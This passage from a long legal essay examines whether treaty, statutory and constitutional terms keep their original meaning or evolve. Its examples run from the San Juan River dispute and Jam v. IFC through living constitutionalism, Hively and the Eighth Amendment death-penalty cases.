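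All three arguments led to the same result, so the case is a poor test of the presumption. The presumption would have mattered if people in 1858 had clearly used the word only for goods and Nicaragua had protested against every tour boat. Skotnikov and Guillaume would then have had reason to side with Nicaragua, while the majority would still have sided with Costa Rica.

### Which treaty words courts have allowed to move

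Guillaume also sorted earlier decisions into those that kept an old meaning and those that allowed it to evolve. These are some of them:

| Words in dispute | Text | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Dispute" | US treaties with Morocco, 1787 and 1836 | Fixed |
| "Centre of the main channel" of a river | British–German agreement, 1890 | Fixed |
| "Mouth" of a river in Lake Chad | Border between Cameroon and Nigeria | Fixed |
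| "Well-being and development" of peoples | Covenant of the League of Nations | Evolving |
| "Territorial status" | Greece's exclusion from the 1928 treaty | Evolving |
| Environmental provisions | Treaty on dams on the Danube, 1977 | Evolving |

This pattern makes some sense. If the meaning of a river's "mouth" could change, a border would move without anyone agreeing to it, and it would be odd for a promise to promote a people's development to bind everyone to ideas from 1919. But the two conditions of the presumption don't explain the pattern. "Dispute" is about as generic as "commerce", as Guillaume's comparison of the cases suggests, yet its meaning stayed fixed. Border treaties are the most permanent of all, yet courts have read their terms in the old sense. The 1858 treaty was also a border treaty, but the majority used its permanence as an argument for letting a word's meaning change.

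Tribunals have sometimes kept part of a text to its original meaning while letting another part change. In 1989 arbitrators interpreted a 1960 agreement between France and Portugal on the sea border between their African colonies. They held that the agreement did not divide kinds of maritime zone that the law had not yet created in 1960. They held that it did divide the continental shelf as later law defined it, because lawyers in 1960 already knew that the shelf's outer limit could move. This test is better than asking whether a word is generic, because it depends on what the parties knew about the particular concept.

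Judges at the World Trade Organization have used the idea of evolving terms in two well-known cases. In *US–Shrimp* (1998), several Asian countries challenged an American ban on shrimp from fleets that did not protect sea turtles. The trade rules allow some measures to conserve "exhaustible natural resources". The challengers said this phrase, written in 1947, meant things like minerals. The Appellate Body, the organisation's highest tribunal, called the phrase evolutionary, read it in the light of present concern for the environment, and found that it covered turtles. (The United States lost anyway, because it had applied the ban unfairly.) The tribunal hardly needed an evolving meaning, because species could already die out in 1947, whether or not the negotiators were thinking about turtles. As with the solvent on the bridge, better knowledge of the facts would have been enough.

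*China–Audiovisual Products* (2009) concerned China's 2001 promise to open its market in "sound recording distribution services". China argued that this meant discs and tapes, not music sent over the internet. The Appellate Body replied that the terms were generic enough that what they apply to could change over time, and that China had made the promise for an indefinite period. This is a claim about the words' extension, and it requires only that their sense was already broad in 2001. The British ruling on "newspaper" went the other way, since the judges there made the physical object part of the definition.

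Legal experts have been reluctant to turn any of this into a firm rule. In 1975 the Institut de droit international, an association of international lawyers, recommended using the usual methods of interpretation to find out whether an undefined concept should have its old or its current meaning. In 2018 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, adopted conclusions on treaties. Under Conclusion 8, the parties' later agreements and practice may help show whether they originally intended a term's meaning to be able to change.

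Later practice is useful evidence, but it can have more than one explanation. Nicaragua's tolerance of the tour boats might show that the parties of 1858 wanted a term whose meaning could evolve, that "comercio" had always covered passengers, or that the two governments made a new agreement in the 1990s. It might also show only that Nicaragua did not mind the boats enough to object.

### "The same immunity" as foreign governments

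American courts apply the *reference canon* to statutes that refer to other law. A reference to a general body of law includes later changes to that law, while a reference to one named provision means the provision as it stood when the statute was passed.

The leading recent case is *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The corporation, which belongs to the World Bank group, lent $450 million in 2008 for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local farmers, fishermen and a village sued it in Washington, alleging that coal dust, ash and water from the cooling system had polluted their surroundings. The corporation claimed immunity under a 1945 Act that gives international organisations the "same immunity from suit" as "is enjoyed by foreign governments". Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but the State Department stopped supporting immunity for their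 commercial activities in 1952, and Congress wrote that limit into law in 1976.

The lower courts followed a 1998 precedent that fixed the immunity at its 1945 level. The US Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to one. In the opinion, which FindLaw publishes, Chief Justice John Roberts began with the wording "same as", which suggests that the two immunities should stay equal. Congress could have written "absolute immunity", and elsewhere in the Act it did define specific protections, such as making the organisations' property "immune from search". It could also have named a date, as it has in other statutes. Roberts compared the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which gives everyone the "same right" to make contracts as white citizens, and which nobody reads as meaning only the rights white citizens had in 1866.

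The reference canon, already well established in 1945, supported this reading. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Canon Aimed at International Organization Immunity* (2018) treats the canon as support for a conclusion the Court had drawn from the plain text. The corporation argued that the canon did not apply because "immunity enjoyed by foreign governments" was a term of art for complete immunity. Roberts replied that the phrase, unlike "fraud" or "forgery", has no content of its own, so one has to look up the rules on foreign governments to find out what it covers.

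In the notation used for forks and carriages, the state of the law is one of the facts in *w*, and the function *f* gives the World Bank whatever immunity governments have. The result was complete immunity in 1945 and limited immunity in 2019, but the sense of the phrase did not change. So *Jam* is compatible with the fixation thesis, and none of the seven justices had to say that an old word had acquired a new meaning.

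Justice Breyer, the lone dissenter, thought the words could be read either way and gave more weight to the Act's history, purpose and consequences. In 1945, Congress wanted to help new international bodies rebuild the world after the war. One of them, the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, was buying and shipping enormous quantities of food and clothing. That work required commercial contracts, and he doubted Congress wanted to expose it to lawsuits. He also noted the effect on development banks, whose main business is lending.

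The majority answered that an organisation's charter can provide for more immunity, and that not every commercial activity exposes an organisation to a suit. It also addressed a provision allowing the President to "withhold, withdraw, condition, or limit" an organisation's immunity. The 1998 court had taken this to mean that Congress wanted the President, rather than changes in the law, to keep the immunity up to date. Roberts thought the provision was for adjusting one organisation's immunity at a time. Breyer's history gives a good reason for Congress to have granted complete immunity, but it doesn't explain why Congress defined the immunity by comparison instead of saying it was complete.

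The canon's rule for general references matches how people talk. If an employer promises a new clerk "the same holidays as the other clerks", she will expect an extra day when they get one. The rule for named provisions is less natural. Someone told to follow "rule 12 of the handbook" would probably follow the current version rather than look for an old copy. Under Britain's Interpretation Act 1978, a reference to another enactment likewise normally means that enactment as amended. The American rule may come more from a worry that legislators will change one law by accident while amending another.

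### Statutes that leave the work to judges

In other statutes Congress has used a phrase that judges are supposed to develop. The standard example is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts "in restraint of trade". Read literally, the phrase would ban almost every contract, since a farmer who promises his horse to one buyer can't sell it to another. The phrase came from the common law, which judges build up case by case, and American courts have treated the Act as an instruction to keep developing its meaning that way. In 1911 the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could never require shops to charge a minimum price. In 2007 it overruled that decision and told courts to weigh the effects of each such agreement, partly because economists had found that some of them help competition.

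This could be partly another case of improved knowledge. If "restraint of trade" always meant agreements that really do harm competition, then the economists found out which agreements the term covered, much as the chemists found out which substances were poisonous, and the judges of 1911 had made a mistake. But people also disagree about what counts as harm, and no experiment will settle that. To the extent that Congress left the question to the courts, their rulings partly create the answer. Unlike the solvent, which was poisonous in 1880 whatever the council thought, a minimum-price agreement was illegal in 1980 because the courts said so, and many such agreements are legal today for the same reason.

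In her concurrence in *New Prime*, the case about the truck driver's "contract of employment", Justice Ginsburg agreed that courts should ordinarily give words the meaning they had when Congress passed the law. But she added that Congress "may design legislation to govern changing times and circumstances" (U.S. Supreme Court, 2019). Her first example was the Sherman Act. Earlier decisions had found that Congress intended the Act's phrase "restraint of trade" to have "changing content". She also cited a securities law that courts read flexibly because of its purpose, and the law against racketeering, which depends on a "pattern" of crimes. The Court had said that it couldn't fix the limits of a pattern in advance and would have to work them out in future cases.

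These examples show that Congress sometimes leaves judges to develop a statute's meaning, but not how to tell when it has. Ginsburg ended by quoting a line from a 1999 case, that words in statutes "can enlarge or contract their scope" as the law or the world changes. An originalist could accept that sentence, because it is only about scope. OnLabor's *Is New Prime a Poison Pill for Title VII* suggests she had a practical motive and may have feared that judges would misapply the reasoning of *New Prime* to upcoming cases about employers who dismissed gay and transgender workers. In *Bostock* the Court ruled for those workers without relying on any change of meaning.

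### Telling an open term from hindsight

A judge who already knows how a word has changed can easily persuade herself that its authors wanted it to. One safeguard is to ask whether a lawyer could have picked out the term on the day the text was adopted, without knowing what would happen later. The main signals from these cases do unequally well:

| Signal | Example | Visible from the start? |
|---|---|---|
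| The text makes a comparison with something that changes, and gives no date | "Same immunity … as is enjoyed" | Yes |
| Nearby provisions define their content outright, and this one does not | "Immune from search" in the same Act | Yes |
| The phrase comes from judge-made law and would be unworkable if taken literally | "Restraint of trade" | Largely |
| The parties knew that the concept was still developing | "Continental shelf" in 1960 | Yes, if records survive |
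| The word is generic and the text has no end date | "Comercio" | Yes, but it picks out too much |
| The parties later acted as if the wider meaning applied | Tour boats on the San Juan | No |

A date, a reference to a named provision, or a term that fixes a border or a measurement is evidence that the authors did not leave the meaning open to change. A provision that gives someone else the job of updating the text is weaker evidence of the same thing.

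Even the best signal leaves room for argument. The wording in *Jam* dates from 1945, but for two decades the federal appeals court in Washington read it differently from how the justices later did. Still, the justices could have defended their reading to a lawyer in 1945 using only the text and a canon she already knew.

The presumption about generic terms works badly because nearly every common noun is generic and most laws have no end date. In the bridge by-law, "carriage" names a class of things, and the council set no date for the rule to lapse. A court that applied the presumption from the San Juan case would therefore have to read the word in the railway sense. Nobody on the council of 1880 could have wanted that. Some members surely knew that words change, but knowing this did not mean they agreed to be bound by whatever the word came to mean.

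Another useful test is whether a court would accept an update in the other direction. The immunity in *Jam* passes, since it did shrink and the organisations lost protection they once had. "Comercio" probably fails. Suppose that by 2100 Spanish speakers use the word only for buying and selling online. Under the court's formula, Costa Rican boats would lose the right to carry coffee down the river, the one thing everybody agrees the treaty allowed in 1858. A court would almost certainly reject that result, and would have to rely on the word's old sense or the treaty's purpose. Either of those might have been enough to decide about the tour boats.

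## Living constitutionalism: changing the law through decisions

Judges who update an open term can say that the people who wrote it wanted them to. Living constitutionalists go further and hold that judges may sometimes change constitutional law even where nobody in the past gave them permission. David Strauss, a law professor at the University of Chicago, developed one of the best-known defences of this view, in which judges have much less freedom than the name "living constitutionalism" suggests.

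### Strauss's common-law constitution

In *The Living Constitution* (2010), Strauss compares constitutional law to the common law, which is the body of rules on contracts, accidents and much else that English and American judges built up through their decisions. A judge with a new case looks for earlier decisions on similar facts and follows them where they fit. If they don't settle the case, she asks which result would be fairer or work better. Her ruling becomes a precedent for later judges. Over decades, a rule can change a great deal through rulings that each change it only a little.

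School segregation shows how this works. In 1896 the US Supreme Court let states separate the races as long as the facilities were equal. In 1938 it held that Missouri could not meet that test by paying a black applicant's fees at a law school in another state. In 1950 it held that a new law school for black students in Texas was not equal to the existing one, partly because it lacked the same reputation. By 1954, when the Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, there was little of "separate but equal" left to overrule. The words of the Fourteenth Amendment had not changed since 1868. The justices did not claim to have learned anything new about their original meaning, and they called the historical evidence inconclusive.

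Balkin summarises Strauss as believing that the real American constitution is something that has grown beyond the text through such decisions. Yet in *Legitimacy, "Constitutional Patriotism," and the Common Law Constitution*, Strauss (2012) insists that the text is binding. A lawyer can argue that later events have made a precedent obsolete, but she can't argue that about a clause of the Constitution.

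Strauss admits that this is puzzling. No court would change the rule that each state has two senators. But courts have ordered states to draw the districts for their own legislatures so that every vote counts equally, although the people who adopted the relevant provisions almost certainly didn't think they required this. Why follow the text but not what its adopters plainly believed? Strauss answers that the text is a *focal point*, something people can agree to follow so that they don't have to reopen every question. For example, everyone needs to know when a president's term ends, and the text settles it. He wants a justification that would persuade even an immigrant who has no attachment to American traditions but is willing to follow the rules.

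This works well for clauses that contain numbers and dates. It explains less about "equal protection of the laws", because people agree on the phrase but disagree about how to apply it. It also gives no special weight to old usage, because if everyone now reads a phrase in its modern sense, that sense is the easiest one to agree on.

Strauss also holds that American free-speech law grew mainly out of precedent. Matthew Steilen's review, *Reason, the common law, and the living constitution*, argues that Strauss's account of the common law cannot support this claim.

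### Women as "persons" in Canada

Canada's constitution of 1867, a British statute, let the Governor General summon "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1927 five women from Alberta asked whether the phrase included women. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously said no. The women appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, and won. The judgment, *Privy Council Appeal No. 121 of 1928* (1929), is usually called *Edwards v. Canada* or the Persons Case.

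Lawyers remember it for one sentence, which describes the Act as having planted "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". But most of the opinion is an ordinary argument about a word. The judges thought that "person" in its original meaning undoubtedly covered both sexes. Readers of older laws had taken it to mean men only because the common law barred women from public office. The Act itself supported the wider reading:

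- Two of its provisions on voting mentioned a "male British subject", so its drafters knew how to exclude women when they wanted to.
- It let any "person" use English or French in certain courts, and nobody supposed that only men had the choice.
- It listed the qualifications of a senator, and being male was not among them.

The judges also mentioned that in May 1867 John Stuart Mill had tried to change "man" to "person" in a British bill to give women the vote. So at least some people at the time thought the two words differed in meaning.

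An originalist could accept nearly all of this. Few people in 1867 can have expected women in the Senate, but their expectations were not part of the word's sense. The best evidence on the other side was about how legislators behave. No woman had sat in any of the colonies' earlier councils or assemblies, and British courts had repeatedly refused to believe that Parliament would make so great a change with a general word. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council replied that custom would have stopped women from even claiming a seat. It also declined to apply the reasoning of other centuries and countries rigidly to modern Canada. Here the idea of growth did affect the decision, by helping the judges choose which old background assumptions to keep.

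The living-tree metaphor later became more important than it had been in the case. According to Honickman (2019), the modern living-tree doctrine began to emerge only in the 1970s. The Supreme Court of Canada has since called it "one of the most fundamental principles of Canadian constitutional interpretation" (quoted in Honickman, 2018, *The Original "Living Tree"*).

### Birching on the Isle of Man

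In 1972 a juvenile court on the Isle of Man, a British dependency, sentenced fifteen-year-old Anthony Tyrer to three strokes of the birch for helping to assault an older pupil. Two policemen held him over a table while a third beat him. The European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, forbids "degrading" punishment. In *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held by six votes to one that the birching was degrading.

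The judges called the Convention "a living instrument" that courts must interpret "in the light of present-day conditions", and said they could not help being influenced by the penal standards that European states now shared. England, Wales and Scotland had abolished sentences of birching in 1948, and Northern Ireland in 1968. But opinion on the island was also a present-day condition. The island's parliament had voted 31 to 1 in 1977 to keep birching for violent crimes, and 31,000 of its roughly 45,000 voters had signed a petition in favour. Reading the Convention by present-day conditions rather than those of 1950 therefore did not settle the case, because the judges still had to choose between the islanders' views and European standards. They chose European standards, and added that the islanders might think birching a good deterrent precisely because it was degrading.

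"Degrading" raises the same difficulty as "unseemly" in the bridge by-law, since it can refer to what people feel or to what really is so. The European Court of Human Rights used both ideas. It relied on European practice and also on the nature of the act, in which officials who were strangers to the boy used violence on him under a court order and treated him as an object in their power. The act would have had the same nature in 1950, so if that was enough, birching had been degrading all along and the judges didn't need to treat the Convention as a living instrument. If shared European standards were essential, a punishment that was lawful at the signing could have become unlawful later, on no particular date. The court didn't say which view it took. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge and lone dissenter, thought the key fact was that the offender was a juvenile, and that the majority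 had given this too little weight in interpreting "degrading".

### Accepting the old meaning without obeying it

Much of the disagreement between originalists and living constitutionalists is about whether original meaning should bind legal practice. Solum lists eleven kinds of living constitutionalism, and ten of them reject the constraint principle, which says that it should. Supporters of those ten can still accept the fixation thesis, that a text's meaning is settled when it is adopted. The remaining kind rejects fixation. Its supporters think a constitution gets its authority from the consent of people now alive, so its words should bind them with the meaning those words have today. They would therefore have to read "domestic violence" in the Constitution as violence within a household.

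Suppose a historian proves that "unseemly" in the by-law of 1880 meant whatever offended the townspeople at the time. A magistrate can accept this and still refuse to fine a van driver for carrying underclothes, because he thinks the prudery of the 1880 council shouldn't govern the town today. More evidence about what the word meant won't change his mind. Someone would have to persuade him that only the present council may change the rule.

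The usual arguments for constraint are therefore political and moral. *Semantic Originalism* (Solum, 2009) describes one from popular sovereignty, that the people approved only the meaning they ratified, and one from the rule of law, that fixed content keeps constitutional rules stable and predictable. But Solum also says that an overriding moral reason can outweigh the duty to follow the text.

In his later work, he explains that constraint would require constitutional doctrine to be consistent with what the text communicated, to reflect all of it, and to be fairly traceable to it. He does not fault judges for departing from a meaning that nobody could reasonably have discovered, and he allows them to correct old mistakes gradually to avoid upheaval.

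Even a judge who accepts all this will often have to go beyond discovering what the text communicated, which Solum calls *interpretation*, to giving it legal effect, which he calls *construction*. Construction is mechanical for "two Senators", but for "the freedom of speech" a judge may know everything about eighteenth-century usage and still have to devise a rule on how close to a polling station campaigners may stand. Solum calls the cases that the original meaning leaves open the *construction zone*.

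Originalists disagree about how big this zone is. McGinnis and Rappaport think it is tiny or empty. Balkin, who accepts both fixation and constraint, thinks it is large enough to justify most of the liberal decisions of the mid-twentieth century. Solum suggests several ways to limit judges' discretion inside it, such as having them defer to Congress, follow the provision's original purpose, or follow precedent very strictly. An originalist who chose precedent would decide cases in this zone much as Strauss does, but they would still differ when a long line of decisions contradicted a clear original meaning.

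### When practice settles an unclear text

James Madison, one of the Constitution's main drafters, expected some of its meaning to emerge through use. In *The Federalist* No. 37 (1788), he wrote that all new laws are somewhat obscure until discussion and court decisions have "liquidated and ascertained" their meaning. "Liquidated" here means "made clear", a sense that is now rare.

William Baude, a law professor who defends a form of originalism, reconstructs the idea in his article *Constitutional Liquidation* (2019). He says liquidation has three conditions. The text must be unclear. Officials must have followed a course of practice based on deliberate reasoning about the Constitution, not just habit or convenience. And the practice must have settled the dispute, meaning the losing side came to accept it and the public approved.

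The standard example is the national bank. In 1791 Madison argued in Congress that the Constitution gave it no power to create one. Congress created one anyway, and it operated for twenty years. As president in 1815, Madison vetoed a bill for a second bank because he thought it badly designed, but he said that all three branches, with the apparent support of the nation, had settled the constitutional question. The next year he signed another bill for a second bank.

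Under liquidation, practice can settle which reading to adopt when the text leaves several open, but it can't contradict the text. That makes liquidation easier for originalists to accept than Strauss's theory. It also gives Congress and presidents a role, whereas the common law is mostly the work of judges. But it can be hard to decide when a text is unclear. In 1791 Madison argued that the Constitution did not allow a bank, not that it was unclear about one. Perhaps he later decided that reasonable people could differ, but a critic might say that he let practice override what he took to be the meaning.

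### Updating a statute in the open

William Eskridge proposed in 1987 that judges should read statutes "dynamically", in light of present conditions. He wanted them to consider the text, what the legislature originally expected, and how society and the law have developed since. A clear text would normally prevail, but where the text is unclear and conditions differ greatly from what the legislature assumed, he argued that later developments should count for more. Scalia disagreed, writing in a 2011 dissent that Solum quotes that the Supreme Court had sometimes approved a living Constitution, but "it has never approved a living United States Code".

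Kimberly Hively taught part-time at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, which turned her down for full-time posts and then did not renew her contract. She sued under Title VII, alleging that the college did this because she is a lesbian. Title VII bans job discrimination "because of" sex, and the Supreme Court later applied it in *Bostock*. Before Hively's case, federal appeals courts had uniformly rejected claims like hers, as Eskridge notes in *Title VII's Statutory History and the Sex Discrimination Argument*. In 2017 the full federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for her, eight to three, according to the ABA Journal's *Title VII protects gay workers, 7th Circuit rules*.

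The majority opinion in the Seventh Circuit's *Kimberly Hively v. Ivy Tech Community College* (2017) relied partly on the same comparison with an employee of the other sex that the Supreme Court would use three years later. Judge Richard Posner joined the opinion but preferred different reasoning. He described three kinds of interpretation. Judges can look for the meaning the legislators intended. They can infer an unwritten intention, as when they let an ambulance into a park that bans vehicles. Or they can give an old text a new meaning that suits the present, which he called "judicial interpretive updating". He thought updating required a long interval after enactment, and that courts did it often. For example, the Supreme Court has treated flag-burning as "speech", though nothing suggests that the people who adopted the First Amendment thought the word covered it.

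Posner wanted his colleagues to say openly that they were giving the statute a meaning that the Congress of 1964 would not have accepted. He was admirably frank about this, but less clear about what had changed. He wrote that "sex" in Title VII now has a broader meaning, yet he conceded that anyone asked for Hively's sex today would answer that she is a woman, not that she is a lesbian. Judge Diane Sykes, dissenting, found that dictionaries from 1969 and 2013 defined the word in much the same way, so there was little sign that its meaning had changed. Americans' attitudes toward gay people had changed, and Posner thought that judges could act on that change without waiting for Congress.

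Sykes called the result "a statutory amendment courtesy of unelected judges". She agreed that a statute can reach cases its authors never thought of, and that Congress has left a few laws, such as the Sherman Act, for judges to develop. But she did not think Title VII was one of them. She saw the change in public opinion as a reason for Congress to amend the law.

### Unelected judges and dead founders

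Her objection applies even more strongly to constitutional cases, because Congress can't reverse a constitutional ruling by passing a law. Strauss replies that elected officials still have some influence over the courts. Presidents choose federal judges, senators confirm them, and legislatures can resist their rulings, so a decision that never gains wide acceptance is less likely to survive. On his theory, long public acceptance is also a reason to think a principle is correct, whereas an originalist would have to reject even a popular principle if the historical evidence went against it. His reply is only partly reassuring, because federal judges serve for life and "separate but equal" survived for 58 years.

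Living constitutionalists object that the dead should not rule the living, an argument that goes back to Thomas Jefferson. No one now alive voted on the Constitution of 1787 or the Fourteenth Amendment of 1868, and women had almost no say in either. Originalists answer that the living are free to amend the text, but in practice they rarely can. In 1972 Congress proposed an Equal Rights Amendment, which would have banned discrimination by sex, but only 35 of the necessary 38 states had ratified it by the deadline. The Supreme Court had begun in 1971 to strike down laws that treated the sexes differently, and by the 1990s its reading of the Fourteenth Amendment did most of what the failed amendment would have done.

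Both sides can cite this history. Living constitutionalists can argue that judges made a change most Americans wanted, which a minority of states could otherwise have blocked for good. Originalists can reply that the country followed the proper procedure, the proposal failed, and the judges enacted it anyway.

The difficulty of amendment is a weaker argument for letting judges update statutes. Congress can amend Title VII by passing an ordinary law, and has done so. Posner said that judicial updating spares legislators some of the work of revising old statutes, but a legislature may also leave a law alone because its members disagree about changing it.

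Respect for precedent can prevent the unpredictability that critics also attribute to living constitutionalism. A lawyer advising a client about free speech will usually learn more from the last fifty years of decisions than from the newspapers of 1791. Originalist judges can upset expectations too, when they overrule settled decisions that they think the text does not support. The law's predictability depends heavily on how readily judges overrule precedent, whichever theory they hold.

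Strauss accepts that the common-law method can produce bad results. He gives the example of *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporations to spend money on elections and which the justices decided by essentially that method. He defends the method as more likely than originalism to be reasonably just, and as the system Americans already have and generally accept. That last claim was easier to make in 2012 than under the Court's present majority. Lawyers who reject originalism now have to respond to it, and Isozaki gives them strategies and citations for doing so in *Countering Originalism* (2025).

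### Precedent as a dated record of readings

Whatever its faults as a way of making law, a system of precedent produces good records. Each decision has a date, a named court, a set of facts and a stated reading of the text. In *Hively*, the judges could list their own court's rulings from 1984, 2000 and 2003 that Title VII did not cover sexual orientation, and they expressly overruled them. A reader can therefore see what the old reading was, when it ended and which court ended it.

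A statement of what a court held in a given year stays true after a later decision overrules that holding. For example, it is still true that in 2003 the Seventh Circuit held that Title VII does not cover sexual orientation. The shorter statement "Title VII does not cover sexual orientation" correctly described the law that judges in Chicago applied in 2003, but it is now false. Someone who stored only the shorter statement, without the court or the date, would not know that it needed checking.

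The judges in *Hively* disagreed about what Title VII had meant in the years in between. The majority treated the old rulings as mistakes, and didn't find it surprising that lower courts could be wrong for so long. In 1994, for example, the Supreme Court had rejected a reading of another statute that all eleven regional appeals courts had followed, most of them for over thirty years. On this account, Title VII already protected gay workers in 1990, although no appeals court knew it, just as the solvent on the bridge was already poisonous in 1880. Posner thought the old reading had been right for its time and the meaning had changed since, so a gay worker would have had no protection in 1990.

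Both accounts led to the same order in Hively's case, but the majority's explains it better. Ivy Tech had turned her down years before the ruling, when this was lawful under Title VII according to the precedents in its region. If those precedents were mistaken, as the majority held, the college had broken the law without knowing it. But if they were right until the meaning changed, someone has to say when it changed and whether that was before the college made its decision.

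## Cruel and unusual punishments: one phrase under each approach

Dates matter in the same way in the law on punishment. In 1989 the US Supreme Court let states execute people for murders they had committed at sixteen or seventeen, but in 2005 it held that the Eighth Amendment forbids this. The amendment's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" has had the same wording since 1791. Judges and scholars have applied most of the methods of interpretation to it and reached very different results.

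### From Titus Oates to the Eighth Amendment

The phrase comes from the English Bill of Rights of 1689, which also condemned excessive bail and fines. Members of Parliament soon applied it to the case of Titus Oates, a clergyman who had invented a Catholic plot to murder the king and given false testimony that got innocent men hanged. In 1685 judges had sentenced him to be brutally whipped through the streets of London, imprisoned for life, and put in the pillory several times a year. English judges routinely ordered whippings and the pillory, but Oates's defenders complained that no court had ever punished perjury this way.

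Virginia put the same ban into its Declaration of Rights in 1776, and the Eighth Amendment followed in 1791. According to the American Society of Comparative Law's *The Curious, Consequential History of "Cruel and Unusual Punishments"*, Patrick Henry and George Mason took the words to prohibit torture. But in the congressional debate of 1789, Samuel Livermore of New Hampshire objected that villains often deserve a whipping, or perhaps to have their ears cut off, and asked whether the clause would one day prevent such punishments because they were cruel. So at least one congressman thought the clause might forbid punishments then in use, though he was arguing against it and had a motive to exaggerate its reach.

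### The evolving-standards test as a procedure

Albert Trop, an American soldier, deserted his post in Casablanca in 1944 and gave himself up the next day. He automatically lost his citizenship when he was dishonourably discharged (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*). In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958) the Supreme Court ruled for him. Chief Justice Earl Warren, writing for four justices, said that the Eighth Amendment "must draw its meaning from the evolving standards of decency" of a maturing society.

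Matusiak, Vaughn and Del Carmen (2014), in *Progression of "Evolving Standards of Decency" in U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*, trace the idea behind Warren's phrase to an earlier case, *Weems v. United States* (1910), in which the Court struck down a sentence of twelve years' hard labour in irons for falsifying records. They add that the phrase began as dicta, remarks that a decision does not depend on, and only later became the rule.

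"Decency" is no easier to measure than "unseemly", so later justices worked out a procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) follows roughly these steps:

1. Count the legislatures that allow the punishment and those that forbid it. The justices regard legislation as the best objective evidence of current values.
2. Look at practice, meaning how often juries impose the punishment and states carry it out.
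3. See which way the laws have been moving.
4. Ask whether the judges themselves have any reason to disagree with the result, for example because the punishment does serve retribution or deterrence.

The justices had used a version of this procedure twice on one day in 1989. *Penry v. Lynaugh* concerned murderers with intellectual disability, which the opinions call "mental retardation", then the standard term. *Stanford v. Kentucky* concerned murderers aged sixteen and seventeen. In both cases the Court found that too few states barred the punishment to show a national consensus against it.

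Public opinion on the first group was already shifting. In 1986 Georgia had executed Jerome Bowden, who had an IQ of 65, and the protests apparently led to the first state law against such executions. Daryl Atkins, who had an IQ of 59, had helped to kidnap and kill an airman in Virginia. Between *Penry* and the hearing of his appeal, sixteen more states changed their laws, and only five states executed anyone with a known IQ below 70. The Court ruled for Atkins by six votes to three.

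The U.S. Supreme Court's *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) did the same for the second group. At seventeen, Christopher Simmons had tied up Shirley Crook and thrown her off a railway bridge in Missouri. He had told his friends beforehand that they could get away with it because they were minors. The Court voted five to four to spare him from execution.

| Case | Group | Death-penalty states that exempted the group | Execution |
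|---|---|---|---|
| *Penry* (1989) | People with an intellectual disability | 2 | Allowed |
| *Stanford* (1989) | People aged 17 at the time of the crime | 12 of 37 | Allowed |
| *Atkins* (2002) | People with an intellectual disability | 18 of 38 | Forbidden |
| *Roper* (2005) | People under 18 at the time of the crime | 18 of 38 | Forbidden |

Of the 38 states with the death penalty, 18 (47 percent) barred it for juvenile offenders. The Court in *Roper* found a majority by adding the twelve states that had no death penalty, which makes 30 of 50. Justice Scalia objected to counting those twelve, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Featured Supreme Court Opinions*. Either count can be defended. A state that executes nobody doesn't want to execute juvenile offenders, but its legislators may object to all executions and have no view about age.

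In his *Atkins* dissent, Scalia cut the eighteen states to seven, because most of the new laws protected only future defendants and not people already on death row. He also attacked the third step, arguing that every death-penalty state had allowed the execution of intellectually disabled people fourteen years earlier, so the laws could hardly have moved in any other direction. This is a good criticism of relying on direction alone, but it ignores speed, and sixteen states changing their laws in thirteen years is fast. *Roper* is more vulnerable to this criticism, because only five states had stopped executing juveniles in the fifteen years since *Stanford*. The *Atkins* majority had cited that slow pace as a contrast that made its own evidence look strong, but three years later, in *Roper*, the Court found the same pace sufficient.

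A trend can also reverse. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out in 1988 that American states began abolishing the death penalty in 1846, and that executions stopped for several years from 1968. A judge in 1972 might have wrongly inferred that the country had rejected the punishment, but many states soon brought it back. She argued that if the Court had announced a consensus then, legislatures would probably have been unable to revive the death penalty. Legislatures can still defy a ruling, as Florida did in 2023 when it made child rape a capital crime, but few will pass laws that courts refuse to apply. The first step therefore produces little new evidence after a ruling.

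*Graham v. Florida* (2010) concerned life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone. The federal government and 37 states allowed the sentence, but the justices could find fewer than 130 prisoners serving it, more than half of them in Florida. They gave more weight to its rarity than to the statutes, and struck it down. Courts have seldom used the clause to limit punishment outside death-penalty cases and life sentences for juveniles (*Excavating the Punishment Clause*, 2025).

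*Atkins* also considered a wider range of evidence. In a footnote, the majority cited professional bodies, churches, opinion polls and the views of other countries. Chief Justice Rehnquist wanted to consider only legislation and jury verdicts, and doubted that the polls met scientific standards. The law professor Jordan Steiker, in *Hamm v. Smith and the future of capital punishment*, explains that the dissenters cared so much because all of these sources were turning against the death penalty in general, so courts might one day use the same method to abolish it.

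The first three steps don't require the amendment's meaning to change, although Warren wrote that it draws its *meaning* from current standards. If the clause forbids whatever offends the public when the punishment takes place, only the facts have changed, as they might with "unseemly" in the by-law. The fourth step is different because it relies on a justice's own view of a punishment, which is not a fact about public opinion. In *Roper* the majority reasoned that juveniles are less mature, more easily led and less settled in character than adults, so they deserve less blame and are harder to deter. O'Connor accepted evolving standards but dissented because she thought this moral judgement, rather than the counts, had decided the case. She was probably right about that, since the counts could be read either way.

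### Originalists who disagree about the original meaning

Ronald Harmelin received life without parole in Michigan for possessing more than 650 grams of cocaine. He argued that the sentence was out of proportion to the crime, and lost in *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991). Scalia argued that "cruel and unusual" had meant different things in England in 1689 and America in 1791. In 1689, it described a punishment that went beyond a judge's powers under law and precedent, which was the complaint about Oates. Scalia said the Americans of 1791 couldn't have meant that, because the new federal government had no tradition of punishments for its judges to depart from. He concluded that they were banning certain kinds of punishment, such as the rack, and not sentences that were too long. Only Rehnquist joined this part of the opinion.

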